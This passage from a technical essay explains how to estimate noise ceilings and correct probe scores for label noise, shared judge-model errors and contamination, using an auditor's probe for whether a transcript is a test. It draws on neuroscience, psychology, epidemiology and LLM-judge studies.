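Each φₖ is a pattern of responses across the stimuli, and wₖ is how strongly the recording site expresses that pattern in a given repeat. For annotators, one pattern might be "the transcript contains a multiple-choice question" and another "the user sounds unnatural", with weights for how much each annotator cares about them. If the weights are the same in every repeat, the repeats have the same signal. The weights usually differ between people, and they can also differ between two sessions with the same person or between the first time someone sees a picture and later times.

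The researchers derived a formula for each method except prediction from other people, which they analyzed geometrically. They then tested the results on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling. Each simulation had a 10-by-10 grid of sites. To make repeats differ in their signal, they moved the places on the grid where each pattern was strongest. They compared the simulations with three real datasets:

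- **THINGS fMRI1:** one participant saw 100 images 12 times each. The data cover 1,049 small volumes of the primary visual cortex.
- **THINGS EEG2:** one participant saw 200 images 80 times each while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity. Each combination of 17 channels and 100 time points counts as a site.
- **Sherlock:** 16 people each watched a 48-minute television episode once in a scanner, so the repeats are different people. The data cover 623 volumes in two visual areas and 1,976 time points.

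In simulations where every repeat had the same signal, the split-half and across-trial variance methods both recovered the true ceiling for averaged responses, apart from some error at low ceilings. For single repeats, leave-one-out correlation approached the true ceiling from below, and trial-to-mean correlation approached it from above.

When the repeats differed in their signal, every method gave too low a ceiling. The across-trial variance method counts real differences between people as noise. Its estimate becomes

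√[(var(s) − V/(n − 1)) / (var(s) + σ²/n)]

where V is the variance of the weights across repeats, added up over the patterns, and s is the signal that remains after averaging the n repeats. With the example's numbers and V = 3, four annotators give an estimate of 0.69 when the true ceiling is 0.80. The auditor would report 81% of the ceiling instead of 70%. With forty annotators the error almost disappears, at 0.96 against 0.97.

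More repeats don't help the methods for single repeats in the same way. Leave-one-out and trial-to-mean correlation both converge to a value below the true ceiling, because the average across people imperfectly predicts any one person. In the simulations, trial-to-mean correlation fell below the true ceiling from about eight repeats onwards, so it was no longer an upper bound. Prediction from other people did better than leave-one-out correlation on the Sherlock data, but in the simulations it leveled off far below the true ceiling. Maier and colleagues suggest that these underestimates may explain why published models often score above ceilings that researchers estimated this way.

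Whether 0.69 is too low a ceiling for a probe depends on what the auditor wants to predict. The true ceiling of 0.80 applies to predicting the average of these four people's labels, including the effect of any leanings they share. If the same four people labelled the training set, the probe could learn those leanings, and 0.80 is the right ceiling. If other people labelled it and the auditor cares about what people in general would say, 0.69 is about right.

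Weak signals instead make the estimated ceiling too high when there are few stimuli (in the Sherlock data, a short recording). Suppose the true reliability is zero and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.04 or −0.04. The negative estimate gives a ceiling of zero, and the positive one gives √0.04 = 0.20. The average ceiling is then 0.10, even though the reliability estimates correctly average to zero. Maier and colleagues saw this bias in the split-half and across-trial variance methods at sites with a low true ceiling and few repeats. Until the signal stands out from the random error, their bound on the bias shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of stimuli. The auditor's stimuli are the test transcripts. A thousand should be enough for a fairly common and reasonably clear concept, but a few dozen may not be.

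All of these methods also overestimate the ceiling when the repeats share noise, because the formulas assume independent errors and so treat anything that recurs across repeats as signal. In a scanner, slow drift during a session can cause this, but researchers can filter most of it out. They have no such filter for mistakes that annotators or judge models share.

Maier and colleagues recommend the following estimators.

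| | Scoring against the average of the repeats | Scoring against one repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats have the same signal | Across-trial variance, which has no systematic error apart from the effects of having few stimuli | Leave-one-out correlation as a lower bound and trial-to-mean correlation as an upper bound, unless the repeat has less than half the average noise variance |
| Repeats differ in their signal | Across-trial variance as a lower bound | The highest of leave-one-out correlation, prediction from the other repeats and variants of it, as a lower bound; researchers should choose among them on separate validation data |

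The split-half method is not in the table because it serves much the same purpose but is more complicated. It needs an even number of repeats and is accurate only if all the repeats are about equally noisy.

The real datasets can't show how large the errors are in practice. The curves from the brain data had the shapes the theory predicts, but many different true ceilings would produce the same curves. When people differ, the true ceiling for averaged responses could be anywhere between the across-trial variance estimate and 1, so Maier and colleagues advise reporting an interval. It runs from the uncorrected score to the score divided by the lower bound on the ceiling, capped at 1. If 0.80 were only a lower bound, the auditor would report 0.56 to 0.70.

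### What could count as a repeat for a probe

A repeated label is useful only if it measures the same thing the probe is trying to predict, with new errors. Independent annotators come closest to this because they have different habits and lapses of attention, although they may share a misunderstanding if they all read the same instructions.

Resampled responses count as repeated measurements only for some labels. If the label is how often a model solves a given problem, each new attempt measures the same rate again. But resampling doesn't repeat the measurement of whether a particular reply is deceptive, because each new reply is a separate item with its own activations and correct label.

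For success rates, the noise variance follows from the number of attempts, so the auditor doesn't even need to split them. If the true rates average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.96 with 50 attempts per problem and 0.74 with five. If the model improves until the rates average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ceiling with five attempts falls to 0.62. This bears on the success rates that Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated from five attempts. With the invented rates above, label noise alone would lower a correlation of 0.58 to about 0.49, roughly half of the fall to 0.40 that they saw as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. (Theirs were rank correlations, for which this ceiling is only approximate.)

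Paraphrases are harder to interpret. Rewording a transcript can show whether a label depends on superficial phrasing, but it also changes the probe's input and may change whether the transcript looks like a test. Rewording the judge model's instructions leaves the transcript unchanged, but it varies only the errors that depend on the wording of the instructions, and these may be few. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority vote of 100 people as the answer key. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or making the models' outputs more random barely changed this correlation, but asking the models to reason first raised it to 0.46.

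Calling the same judge again is the cheapest way to repeat a measurement but also the worst, because the judge tends to repeat its errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled several verdicts from each judge on a set of difficult comparisons. The correlation between errors in repeated calls was 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax models. Using a majority vote of five calls instead of a single call raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 0.463 to 0.482.

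Using different judge models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent. A common measure is the effective number of independent judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)r], for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested five small open models with two prompt styles each. These ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. The correlation between the errors of strong and weak models was much lower, at 0.07.

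Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators have about twice as many effective votes as the nine models. This comparison favors the humans because a mistake most people make becomes part of the answer key.

Suppose a probe's predictions correlate 0.70 with the concept and are unrelated to the judges' errors. Each transcript again gets four ratings, with a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 9. The table shows how shared errors affect the correction, using error correlations like those that Yang and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues measured. Those correlations come from comparisons between answers, so they are only a rough guide to ratings of transcripts. A correct method would give 0.70 in every row.

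| Source of the four ratings | Error correlation | True ceiling | Estimated ceiling | Observed score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent annotators | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Different small open models | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Repeated calls to a MiniMax model | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
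| Repeated calls to a Qwen3 model | 0.95 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The more errors the ratings share, the higher the estimated ceiling and the smaller the correction. In the bottom row there is almost no correction, although the labels are much worse than in the top row. The interval rule, which would give 0.39 to 0.40, doesn't help because it assumes that the estimated ceiling is too low.

The estimated ceilings in the table are still correct for predicting the judges' ratings, including their consistent mistakes. A probe trained on the same judge's labels could learn those mistakes and score above the true ceiling in the table without being any better at detecting tests.

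To catch shared errors, the auditor needs some labels from a source that doesn't make the same mistakes. For "this conversation is a test", the auditor may only need to look up where a few hundred transcripts came from, if the concept is defined by origin rather than appearance. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of judges stabilized at about 200 items. With trusted ratings on the same scale, the auditor could also estimate the ceiling directly by correlating them with the averaged judge ratings. If the true ceiling were 0.61, as with the MiniMax calls, an estimate from 200 transcripts would have a standard error of about 0.04.

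## Spearman's correction for attenuation and its biases

The auditor's probe had a correlation of 0.56 with the averaged ratings. Dividing by the noise ceiling of 0.80 gave 0.70. That division is half of a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904 for relating two traits when neither can be measured well. Random errors in either measurement pull the observed correlation towards zero, which is called attenuation, and the formula reverses this:

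corrected correlation = r_XY / √(r_XX × r_YY)

Here r_XY is the observed correlation between the measurements X and Y, and r_XX and r_YY are their reliabilities.

### Where the formula comes from

Write each measurement as a true value plus an error, X = x + e and Y = y + d. Assume that the two errors are unrelated to each other and to both true values. The errors then contribute nothing to the covariance, so cov(X, Y) = cov(x, y), but they do widen the spread of each measurement:

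corr(X, Y) = cov(x, y) / [sd(X) × sd(Y)] = corr(x, y) × [sd(x) / sd(X)] × [sd(y) / sd(Y)]

The reliability of X is var(x) / var(X), so the two ratios in brackets are √r_XX and √r_YY. Dividing by both leaves corr(x, y).

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) gives an example in which the true correlation is 0.8, both true variances are 1 and both error variances are 0.75. Each reliability is 1/1.75 = 0.57, so the expected observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of 0.46 but doesn't remove the attenuation.

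If X has no random error, r_XX is 1 and the formula becomes r_XY / √r_YY. Since √r_YY is the noise ceiling, dividing a probe's correlation by the ceiling is Spearman's correction with the probe's reliability set to 1.

### When the probe's score has errors of its own

Setting the probe's reliability to 1 is right for a fixed transcript, because running the same text through the same model twice gives the same activations and the same probe score, apart from tiny numerical differences. The probe may still be bad, perhaps because it had too few training examples, but that isn't the kind of random error Spearman's formula removes.

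Sampled responses are different. Suppose four people rate how much each *prompt* looks like a test, and the probe reads the activations while the model writes a response. A second response to the same prompt would get a different probe score. If the scores from single responses have a reliability of 0.60, the averaged ratings have a reliability of 0.64, and the observed correlation is 0.40, there are two possible corrections:

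- Correcting only for the ratings gives 0.40 / √0.64 = 0.50. This is how well the probe would do from one response if the ratings were free of noise.
- Correcting for both gives 0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.64) = 0.65. This is how well it would do if the auditor also averaged its scores over a very large number of responses.

The higher figure is reasonable for a claim about what the model represents on average when it answers a prompt, but it would be misleading for a monitor that must act on a single response.

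Both corrections assume that the ratings and the probe's scores don't fluctuate together. They would if a judge model labelled the same response that the probe read, because an unusually suspicious response could raise both the label and the probe's score. Davey Smith and Phillips (1996), in *Inflation in epidemiology*, raised this objection to estimates of how salt affects blood pressure, which had been corrected by treating day-to-day changes in a person's sodium level as noise. If blood pressure rises and falls with those changes, the correction is too large. Preliminary data from 65 people in the Gambia suggested that blood pressure might do so, although that study used casual urine samples and the salt estimates used 24-hour collections. An auditor who wants to measure a property of the prompt can avoid the problem by labelling one response to it and running the probe on another. If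 the label is about the particular response, such as whether it is deceptive, differences between responses are part of what the probe should detect and need no correction.

### Yes-or-no labels

Spearman's derivation assumes that errors are unrelated to the true values. Yes-or-no labels that contain mistakes can't meet this assumption, because an error can only lower a true 1 or raise a true 0. *Classical Measurement Errors* explains that, more generally, if the truth is defined independently of the measurements, nothing guarantees that the errors are unrelated to it.

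The formula still works if the judge's mistakes depend only on the true class. Let T be the truth and L the judge's label, both 0 or 1. Suppose the judge wrongly labels a share u of the true negatives as positive, and a share v of the true positives as negative. (These are shares of the true classes, unlike the contamination rates a and b, which are shares of the labelled ones.) The average label is then u when T = 0 and 1 − v when T = 1, or

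average of L given T = u + (1 − u − v) × T

So the label is a rescaled version of the truth plus noise that averages out to zero within each class. Rescaling doesn't change a correlation (as long as u + v is below 1), and the noise is unrelated to the probe's score within each class, so

corr(probe, L) = corr(probe, T) × corr(T, L)

The same equation holds with a second judge in place of the probe. If two judges are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, the correlation between their labels is therefore the square of corr(T, L). Suppose it is 0.49. Then the correlation between either judge's labels and the truth is √0.49 = 0.70, and an observed probe correlation of 0.35 becomes 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50. Two judges that each mislabel 15% of both classes would produce these numbers if the classes were equally common. (AUROC needs a different correction, even with the same labels.)

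If one judge is better than the other, 0.70 is wrong for both. The two judges' labels might correlate with the truth at 0.90 and 0.54, which would also make them correlate with each other at 0.49. The same probe would then have an observed correlation of 0.45 with the better judge and 0.27 with the worse one, and dividing by 0.70 would give 0.64 and 0.39. Csárdi, Franks and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Experimental Noise Reveals That mRNA Levels, Amplified by Post-Transcriptional Processes*, use a version of Spearman's formula that avoids this by combining the observed correlations. With two judges and one probe, it is

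√(r₁ × r₂) / √r₁₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the probe's correlations with each judge and r₁₂ is the judges' correlation with each other. This gives 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.50 again.

Some transcripts are harder to label than others, which is a more serious problem. Suppose both classes are equally common, half of the transcripts in each are easy and never mislabelled, and each judge mislabels 30% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 15%, so the true value of corr(T, L) is still 0.70. But the judges now agree more often, because all their mistakes fall on the same half. Their correlation rises to 0.58, which implies a ceiling of 0.76. If the probe works equally well on both halves, its observed 0.35 is corrected to only 0.46, slightly below the true 0.50. If it works only on the easy half, the label mistakes don't lower its correlation, so a true 0.50 is observed as 0.50 and the correction inflates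 it to 0.66. This second case seems likely, since transcripts that are hard for a judge will often be hard for a probe too.

The ceiling must also be estimated on the same test set as the score. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, emphasize that reliability falls when the people measured differ less from one another, even if the errors stay the same size. Similarly, yes-or-no labels become less reliable when the test set has few positives. A judge that mislabels 15% of each class has a label-to-truth correlation of 0.70 when the classes are equally common, but only 0.39 when 5% of the transcripts are positive. An auditor who estimated 0.70 on a balanced set and then used it to correct a score from realistic traffic would correct far too little.

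### Corrected values above 1

A corrected correlation is a ratio of two estimates, and nothing in the formula keeps it below 1. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) shows how serious this problem can be for inhibition tasks, which measure how well people suppress a distracting response. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the color a word is printed in, and the score is how much they slow down when the word spells a different color. In the flanker task, the distraction comes from arrows around a central one. Published correlations between people's scores on the two tasks run from about −0.05 to 0.23. Psychologists disagree about whether people have no common ability to inhibit responses or noise hides it, and interpreting a low probe score involves much the same problem.

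Rouder and colleagues analyzed 24 existing tasks and found that the noise in single trials was about eight times as large as the real differences between people. In an example with 200 people and typical noise, a true correlation of 0.78 produced an observed correlation of 0.33. They simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80 and applied Spearman's correction. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10.1% were above 1.

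The cause is mostly the denominator. Suppose two judges' labels have a true correlation of 0.10, and the auditor estimates it from 200 transcripts. The standard error is about 0.07, so estimates of 0.03 and 0.17 are both plausible. The first implies a ceiling of 0.17 and the second a ceiling of 0.41. If the probe's true correlation is 0.50, its expected observed correlation is 0.16, and dividing by these ceilings gives corrected values of 0.91 and 0.38. A slightly lower estimate of the ceiling would push the corrected value above 1, even without any error in the 0.16.

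Adding transcripts reduces the random error in the observed correlation, while adding labels per transcript reduces its bias towards zero. Rouder and colleagues explain this in terms of people and trials, which correspond here to transcripts and labels. An auditor with many transcripts but only one noisy label for each gets a very precise estimate that is much too low. Rouder and colleagues also tried hierarchical models, which estimate the noise, the differences between people and the correlations together. These did better than Spearman's correction but were still imprecise. Their main advantage was that they made the uncertainty visible.

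Saccenti and colleagues note that researchers can round corrected values above 1 down to 1. The true correlation can't exceed 1, but rounding hides at least two problems. The first is imprecision. In the simulation, the true correlation was 0.80 and the data were barely enough to distinguish a moderate correlation from a perfect one, yet rounding would have made a tenth of the results look like perfect correlations. The second is a broken assumption. If the corrected value is 1.3 with a standard error of 0.05, chance is not a plausible explanation. Either the auditor has underestimated the reliability, as happens when annotators differ in what they are rating, or the probe and the labels share errors.

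Rounding estimates above 1 down to 1 also biases averages. If the true correlation is close to 1 at every layer, rounding removes the overestimates but keeps the underestimates, so the average over layers is too low. Auditors can cap the upper end of an interval at 1, as Maier and colleagues recommend, if they also report the uncapped estimate.

A large corrected value does not make it more certain that a correlation exists. Csárdi and colleagues point out that the corrected estimate has no p-value of its own, and that the test for an association should use the uncorrected correlation.

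### When the judge and the probe respond to the same surface cue

So far we have assumed that the errors in the labels are unrelated to the probe. If they are related, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low. The review *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* calls it a common misconception that measurement errors unrelated to the outcome always pull an estimate towards zero, and lists dependence between the errors in different variables as one factor that affects the result.

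Saccenti and colleagues derive what happens when part of the error is identical in both measurements. If both true variances are 1 and each measurement has an unshared error variance U and a shared error variance C, then

observed correlation = (true correlation + C) / (1 + U + C)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.75, the observed correlation is 0.46 if the error is unshared and 0.89 if it is shared. With the same shared error and a true correlation of zero, the observed correlation is 0.43. A shared error can also create a correlation between uncorrelated quantities when errors grow with the size of the quantity being measured.

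Probes are especially exposed to this because they are trained to match the labels, whatever the labels depend on. Suppose judge A rates how much each transcript looks like a test, and the variance of its ratings has three unrelated parts, with 50% coming from the concept, 20% from whether the transcript contains a multiple-choice question, and 30% from random noise. A probe that detects only multiple-choice questions would have a correlation of √0.20 ≈ 0.45 with the ratings, even though its correlation with the concept is zero.

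The auditor calls judge A again to estimate its reliability. Both the concept and the effect of the multiple-choice questions recur in the second call, so the reliability is 0.70, the ceiling is 0.84 and the corrected correlation is 0.53. The correction enlarges the correlation more when the judge is noisier. If the concept, the multiple-choice effect and noise made up 25%, 10% and 65% of the variance in the judge's scores, the observed correlation would be 0.32, and the correction would still raise it to 0.53.

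Judge B's ratings are half concept and half random noise, with no influence from multiple-choice questions. The table shows that estimating the reliability with judge B helps only if the auditor also uses judge B's ratings to score the probe. A correct method would give zero in every row.

| Ratings used to score the probe | Ratings compared with them to estimate reliability | Observed correlation | Estimated ceiling | Corrected correlation |
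|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | A second call to judge A | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Judge A | Judge B | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Judge B | Judge A | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

In the middle row, the better judge makes the result worse, because the disagreement about multiple-choice questions lowers the estimated ceiling and the auditor then divides a false association by a smaller number.

Davey Smith and Phillips use yellow fingers to make the same argument. Smokers often have yellow fingers, so yellow fingers predict lung cancer. Judging finger color by eye is unreliable, and correcting for that unreliability strengthens the association with cancer, although yellow fingers don't cause it. Their example of trans fats is even closer to the probe's case. Health-conscious people may underreport trans fat on questionnaires, and they are also less likely to get heart disease. The questionnaires had a correlation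 of only 0.34 with measurements from tissue samples, which appears to justify a huge correction. In one study, the corrected association would have been infinitely strong.

Controlling for the cue removes the false association only if the auditor measures the cue well. Suppose the auditor uses a crude keyword search for multiple-choice questions, and its output correlates at 0.71 with their actual presence. Controlling for it lowers the probe's correlation with judge A's ratings from 0.45 to 0.33 rather than to zero, and the remaining 0.33 looks like evidence for the concept. Davey Smith and Phillips therefore want researchers to correct for errors in control variables as carefully as for errors in the main measurement.

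If the auditor knew the shared error variance C, they could solve the equation above for the true correlation. Estimating C requires some trusted labels, because repeated labels show how much of the error recurs in the labels but not how much of it also affects the probe. For "this conversation is a test", the auditor could take a few hundred transcripts known to be ordinary use and compare the probe's scores on those the judge wrongly called tests with its scores on the rest. If the judge's mistakes depended only on the true class, the two groups' scores would not differ on average. If the judge tended to mistake multiple-choice questions for tests and the probe detected such questions, the probe would score the mislabelled transcripts higher. Unlike controlling for a known cue, this comparison also works for cues nobody has thought of. It is harder to interpret for a concept that comes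 in degrees, because the judge and the probe could both be responding to ordinary transcripts that really are somewhat test-like.

### Is it better not to correct?

Schmidt and Hunter (1996) argue in *Measurement Error in Psychological Research* that failing to correct for measurement error can lead to wrong conclusions, just as improper corrections can. If an auditor reports only the uncorrected 0.56 to avoid the problems above, anyone who reads it as a statement about the concept is implicitly assuming a reliability of 1. That assumption is almost certainly false for labels from people or judge models.

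Research on yeast shows how much Spearman's correction can change a result. Cells copy their genes into mRNA, which carries the instructions for making proteins. Biologists had concluded from modest correlations that mRNA levels explain only 30% to 50% of the variation in protein levels. Csárdi and colleagues compared two sets of mRNA measurements with two sets of protein measurements and found four correlations between 0.60 and 0.64. The correlation was 0.86 between the two mRNA sets and 0.57 between the two protein sets. This put the ceiling on the observed correlation between mRNA and protein at about 0.70, and the corrected correlation was 0.89.

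They also had evidence that did not depend on the formula. As they averaged more measurements together for 549 genes with at least eight measurements of each kind, the share of variance explained rose from 33% to 72% without any correction. Averaging reduces noise, so this rise indicates that noise had been lowering the correlation.

An auditor can run the same test. If the true correlation is 0.70, the probe's correlation should be about 0.39 with a single person's ratings, 0.48 with the average of two and 0.56 with the average of four. Collecting four more ratings per transcript should raise the correlation to about 0.62, and if it stays at 0.56, the correction was wrong.

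Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the probe that detects only multiple-choice questions would pass too. As the auditor averaged more calls to judge A, that probe's correlation with the ratings would rise from 0.45 towards 0.53, as the correction predicts. The test confirms random noise in the labels, but it does not show whether the part that remains after averaging is the concept.

The yeast data also show that the correction depends heavily on which repeated measurements it uses. Repeats within a study typically had correlations of 0.97 for mRNA and 0.93 for protein, because they shared that study's errors. Between studies, the correlations were typically 0.62 and 0.57. Using the within-study figures would have given a ceiling of 0.95 and raised the observed mRNA–protein correlation only from 0.62 to 0.65.

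How well the correction works depends heavily on the data. Csárdi and colleagues simulated 5,000 genes with a true correlation of 0.9 and reliabilities of 0.7. The observed correlation averaged 0.63, and the corrected values had a median of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.007. The case for correcting is very strong with data like these, but much less clear with data as noisy as those from inhibition tasks. For those tasks, an observed correlation of about 0.33 is too low by more than 0.4, but the lowest of Rouder and colleagues' corrected values was off by about as much, and the highest by 0.92.

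Davey Smith and Phillips accept that corrected estimates are useful for showing how large an association might be, but they don't want them presented as the main finding. In the salt study they criticized, the estimated difference in blood pressure for a given difference in sodium was 1.6 mm Hg before correction, 3.5 after one correction and 4.3 after a later one. The projected reduction in cardiovascular deaths ranged from 4% with the uncorrected estimate to 21% with the latest corrected one. Davey Smith and Phillips recommend varying the assumptions and including the uncertainty of the reliability in the final margin of error. *Coordinated outcome-wide analytic methodology for multi-wave analyses of the global flourishing study* similarly uses Spearman's correction as a sensitivity analysis alongside the main results.

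Reporting the uncorrected number first is cautious when the risk is a false discovery, as it usually is in epidemiology, but not when an auditor wants to claim that a model *lacks* a concept. In that case, the corrected value should be at least as prominent.

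## Ceilings for accuracy and AUROC when labels are wrong or annotators disagree

The auditor's main result is an AUROC of 0.74 against yes-or-no labels from a judge model. Spearman's formula doesn't work for AUROC, and the ceiling of 0.85 has so far been only an assumption. How to estimate the ceiling depends on whether the labels are wrong or the transcripts are ambiguous.

### How wrong labels lower AUROC

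The contamination rates are a, the share of transcripts labelled positive that are truly negative, and b, the share labelled negative that are truly positive. Let A be the AUROC that the probe would get with correct labels. A pair of one transcript labelled positive and one labelled negative can then be of four kinds:

| The pair | How common it is | Chance that the one labelled positive scores higher |
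|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Both labels are wrong | ab | 1 − A |
| Both transcripts are truly positive | (1 − a)b | ½ |
| Both transcripts are truly negative | a(1 − b) | ½ |

Multiplying across each row, adding the rows and subtracting ½ gives

observed AUROC − ½ = [(1 − a)(1 − b) − ab] × (A − ½) = (1 − a − b) × (A − ½)

A perfect probe has A = 1, so the ceiling is 1 − (a + b)/2. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, the ceiling is 0.875. The auditor's AUROC of 0.74 is 0.24 above chance. Dividing 0.24 by 1 − a − b = 0.75 gives 0.32, so the corrected AUROC is 0.5 + 0.32 = 0.82.

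Like Spearman's correction for yes-or-no labels, this assumes that the judge's mistakes depend only on a transcript's true class.

Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive this formula for a related problem, in which researchers have some mostly positive examples and treat a pile of unlabelled ones as negatives. They also correct the results at a single cut-off, which matters for a monitor. Suppose the auditor's probe flags 60% of the transcripts labelled positive and 20% of those labelled negative. The corrected rates are

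true positive rate = [(1 − b) × 0.60 − a × 0.20] / (1 − a − b) = 0.65

false positive rate = [(1 − a) × 0.20 − b × 0.60] / (1 − a − b) = 0.12

The correction raises balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, from 0.70 to 0.77. Its distance above chance grows by the same factor as AUROC's. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021) reviews this general result. Because the corrected score is a linear function of the measured one, wrong labels don't change which of two probes scores higher, as long as a + b is below 1. An auditor who only wants to find the best layer can skip the correction, although wrong labels make the differences between layers smaller and harder to distinguish from random variation.

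### Finding the contamination rates

The auditor can estimate a and b by drawing a random sample from each labelled group and having someone reliable recheck the labels. If 20 of 200 transcripts labelled positive turn out to be ordinary use, a is 0.10, and if 30 of 200 labelled negative turn out to be tests, b is 0.15. With samples of this size, a + b has a standard error of about 0.033. An error twice that large would change the corrected AUROC from 0.82 to 0.79 or 0.85.

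Contamination rates are easy to confuse with a judge's error rates. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines contamination rates as shares of the *labelled* groups, but a judge's error rates are usually given as the share of each *true* class that it mislabels. If a judge mislabels 15% of each class and the classes are equally common, both contamination rates are also 0.15 and the ceiling is 0.85. If only 5% of transcripts are tests, the same judge flags 185 of every 1,000 transcripts as tests, and about 142 of these are ordinary use, so a is 0.77, b is 0.01, and the ceiling is 0.61.

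So the AUROC ceiling against a fallible judge depends on how common the positives are, even though AUROC itself doesn't. Balancing the test set between labelled positives and labelled negatives doesn't raise the ceiling, because 77% of the labelled positives are still wrong.

Some papers report enough to calculate a ceiling. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), people rechecked 900 texts that a language model had labelled for hate speech. The labels were 91.3% accurate, but only 78.5% of the texts labelled as hate were hate, so a is 0.215. The model correctly labelled 91.9% of the texts that were hate. Together, these figures imply that b is about 0.03, so a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.88 against these labels.

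The labels' overall accuracy is enough to calculate the AUROC ceiling if the labels are evenly split, because a + b is then twice the error rate and the ceiling equals the accuracy. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's reasoning would reach the right answer. GPT-4o mini provided the labels, but people relabelled the test sets for one of the two models. They agreed with GPT-4o mini on 90.9% to 94.8% of examples, depending on the dataset. That model's scores therefore need no correction for GPT-4o mini's mistakes. The other model's test labels came from GPT-4o mini alone. If they are about as accurate and are evenly split, the ceilings are roughly 0.91 to 0.95.

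Without any trusted labels, the auditor cannot determine a probe's true AUROC from its observed AUROC alone. An observed AUROC of 0.74 is consistent with a true AUROC of 0.82 if a + b = 0.25, and with a perfect probe if a + b = 0.52. Charoenphakdee and colleagues note that identifying the contamination rates from the noisy labels alone requires restrictive assumptions.

Once the auditor has 400 rechecked transcripts, they can also simply score the probe on those transcripts against the trusted labels. The resulting AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.02, which is no worse than the error of the corrected score, and this method requires no assumption about the judge's mistakes. The formula is more useful when the recheck was small, or when someone wants to correct a published score without access to the probe. If both numbers are available, a clear difference between them is a sign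 that the formula's assumption is false.

### When the mistakes depend on the transcript

Real labelling mistakes usually depend on the item. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes several sets of noisy training labels with its benchmark. Two sets imitate human annotators, with errors that depend on the example, which the paper describes as realistic. A third set flips labels at random and is included only for comparison. A fourth comes from a judge model and is 74.9% accurate.

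As with correlations, the damaging case is a probe that shares the judge's mistakes. Take an extreme version in which the probe scores every transcript according to the judge's label, regardless of the truth. Ordinary transcripts that the judge called tests then get the same scores as real tests that it caught. With 500 labels of each kind, a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, there are 525 true positives, of which 75 score like labelled negatives. There are 475 true negatives, of which 50 score like labelled positives. The formula now applies in reverse, with the truth as the contaminated version of the labels:

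true AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 75/525 − 50/475) × 0.24 = 0.68

The correction would report 0.82, so it would move the score in the wrong direction.

Something like this may have happened in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which studied when a model's written reasoning affects its answer. A probe matched the study's labels, many of which came from a judge model, on 78.1% of held-out examples. On 198 examples labelled by people, it matched their labels only 66.7% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 60.6%. If the judge's mistakes had been unrelated to the probe, the probe should have scored higher against better labels. This isn't a clean test, because the examples were different, the people also made mistakes, and the probe's training data came disproportionately from one benchmark.

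The labels in that study were also wrong mostly in one direction. People moved 86 of 119 examples from category B to category A, and only 13 from A to B. The formula can handle this imbalance because it allows a and b to differ. But the mistakes also varied with the source of the question, which is more worrying. In a random sample, the study's labels put 11 of 25 questions from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard in category C, while people put 6 there. For the benchmark MMLU, the counts were 5 and 4 out of 27. These numbers are small, but a probe that can distinguish the benchmarks could learn such a difference.

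*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows how to use accuracy against combined human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the truth, but no such bound can hold for a probe that has learned the annotators' mistakes.

### The best possible score on ambiguous items

If reasonable people disagree about a transcript, rechecking it won't produce a correct label. The auditor can instead estimate how well the best possible predictor would do when scored against one randomly chosen annotator. This requires a soft label η for each transcript, which is the probability that an annotator would call it positive.

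For accuracy, the best predictor always gives the more likely answer, so the ceiling is the average of max(η, 1 − η). For four transcripts with soft labels η of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the ceiling is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.85.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, give formulas for two other scores. Let θ be the overall share of positives. The lowest possible balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy, is

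average of ½ min{η/θ, (1 − η)/(1 − θ)}

The best predictor now labels a transcript positive whenever η is above θ instead of ½. If 5% of transcripts are positive, it flags any transcript with more than a 5% chance of being positive, because a missed positive counts much more than a false alarm when positives are rare. With balanced classes, the formula reduces to the average of min(η, 1 − η), which is 0.15 in the example.

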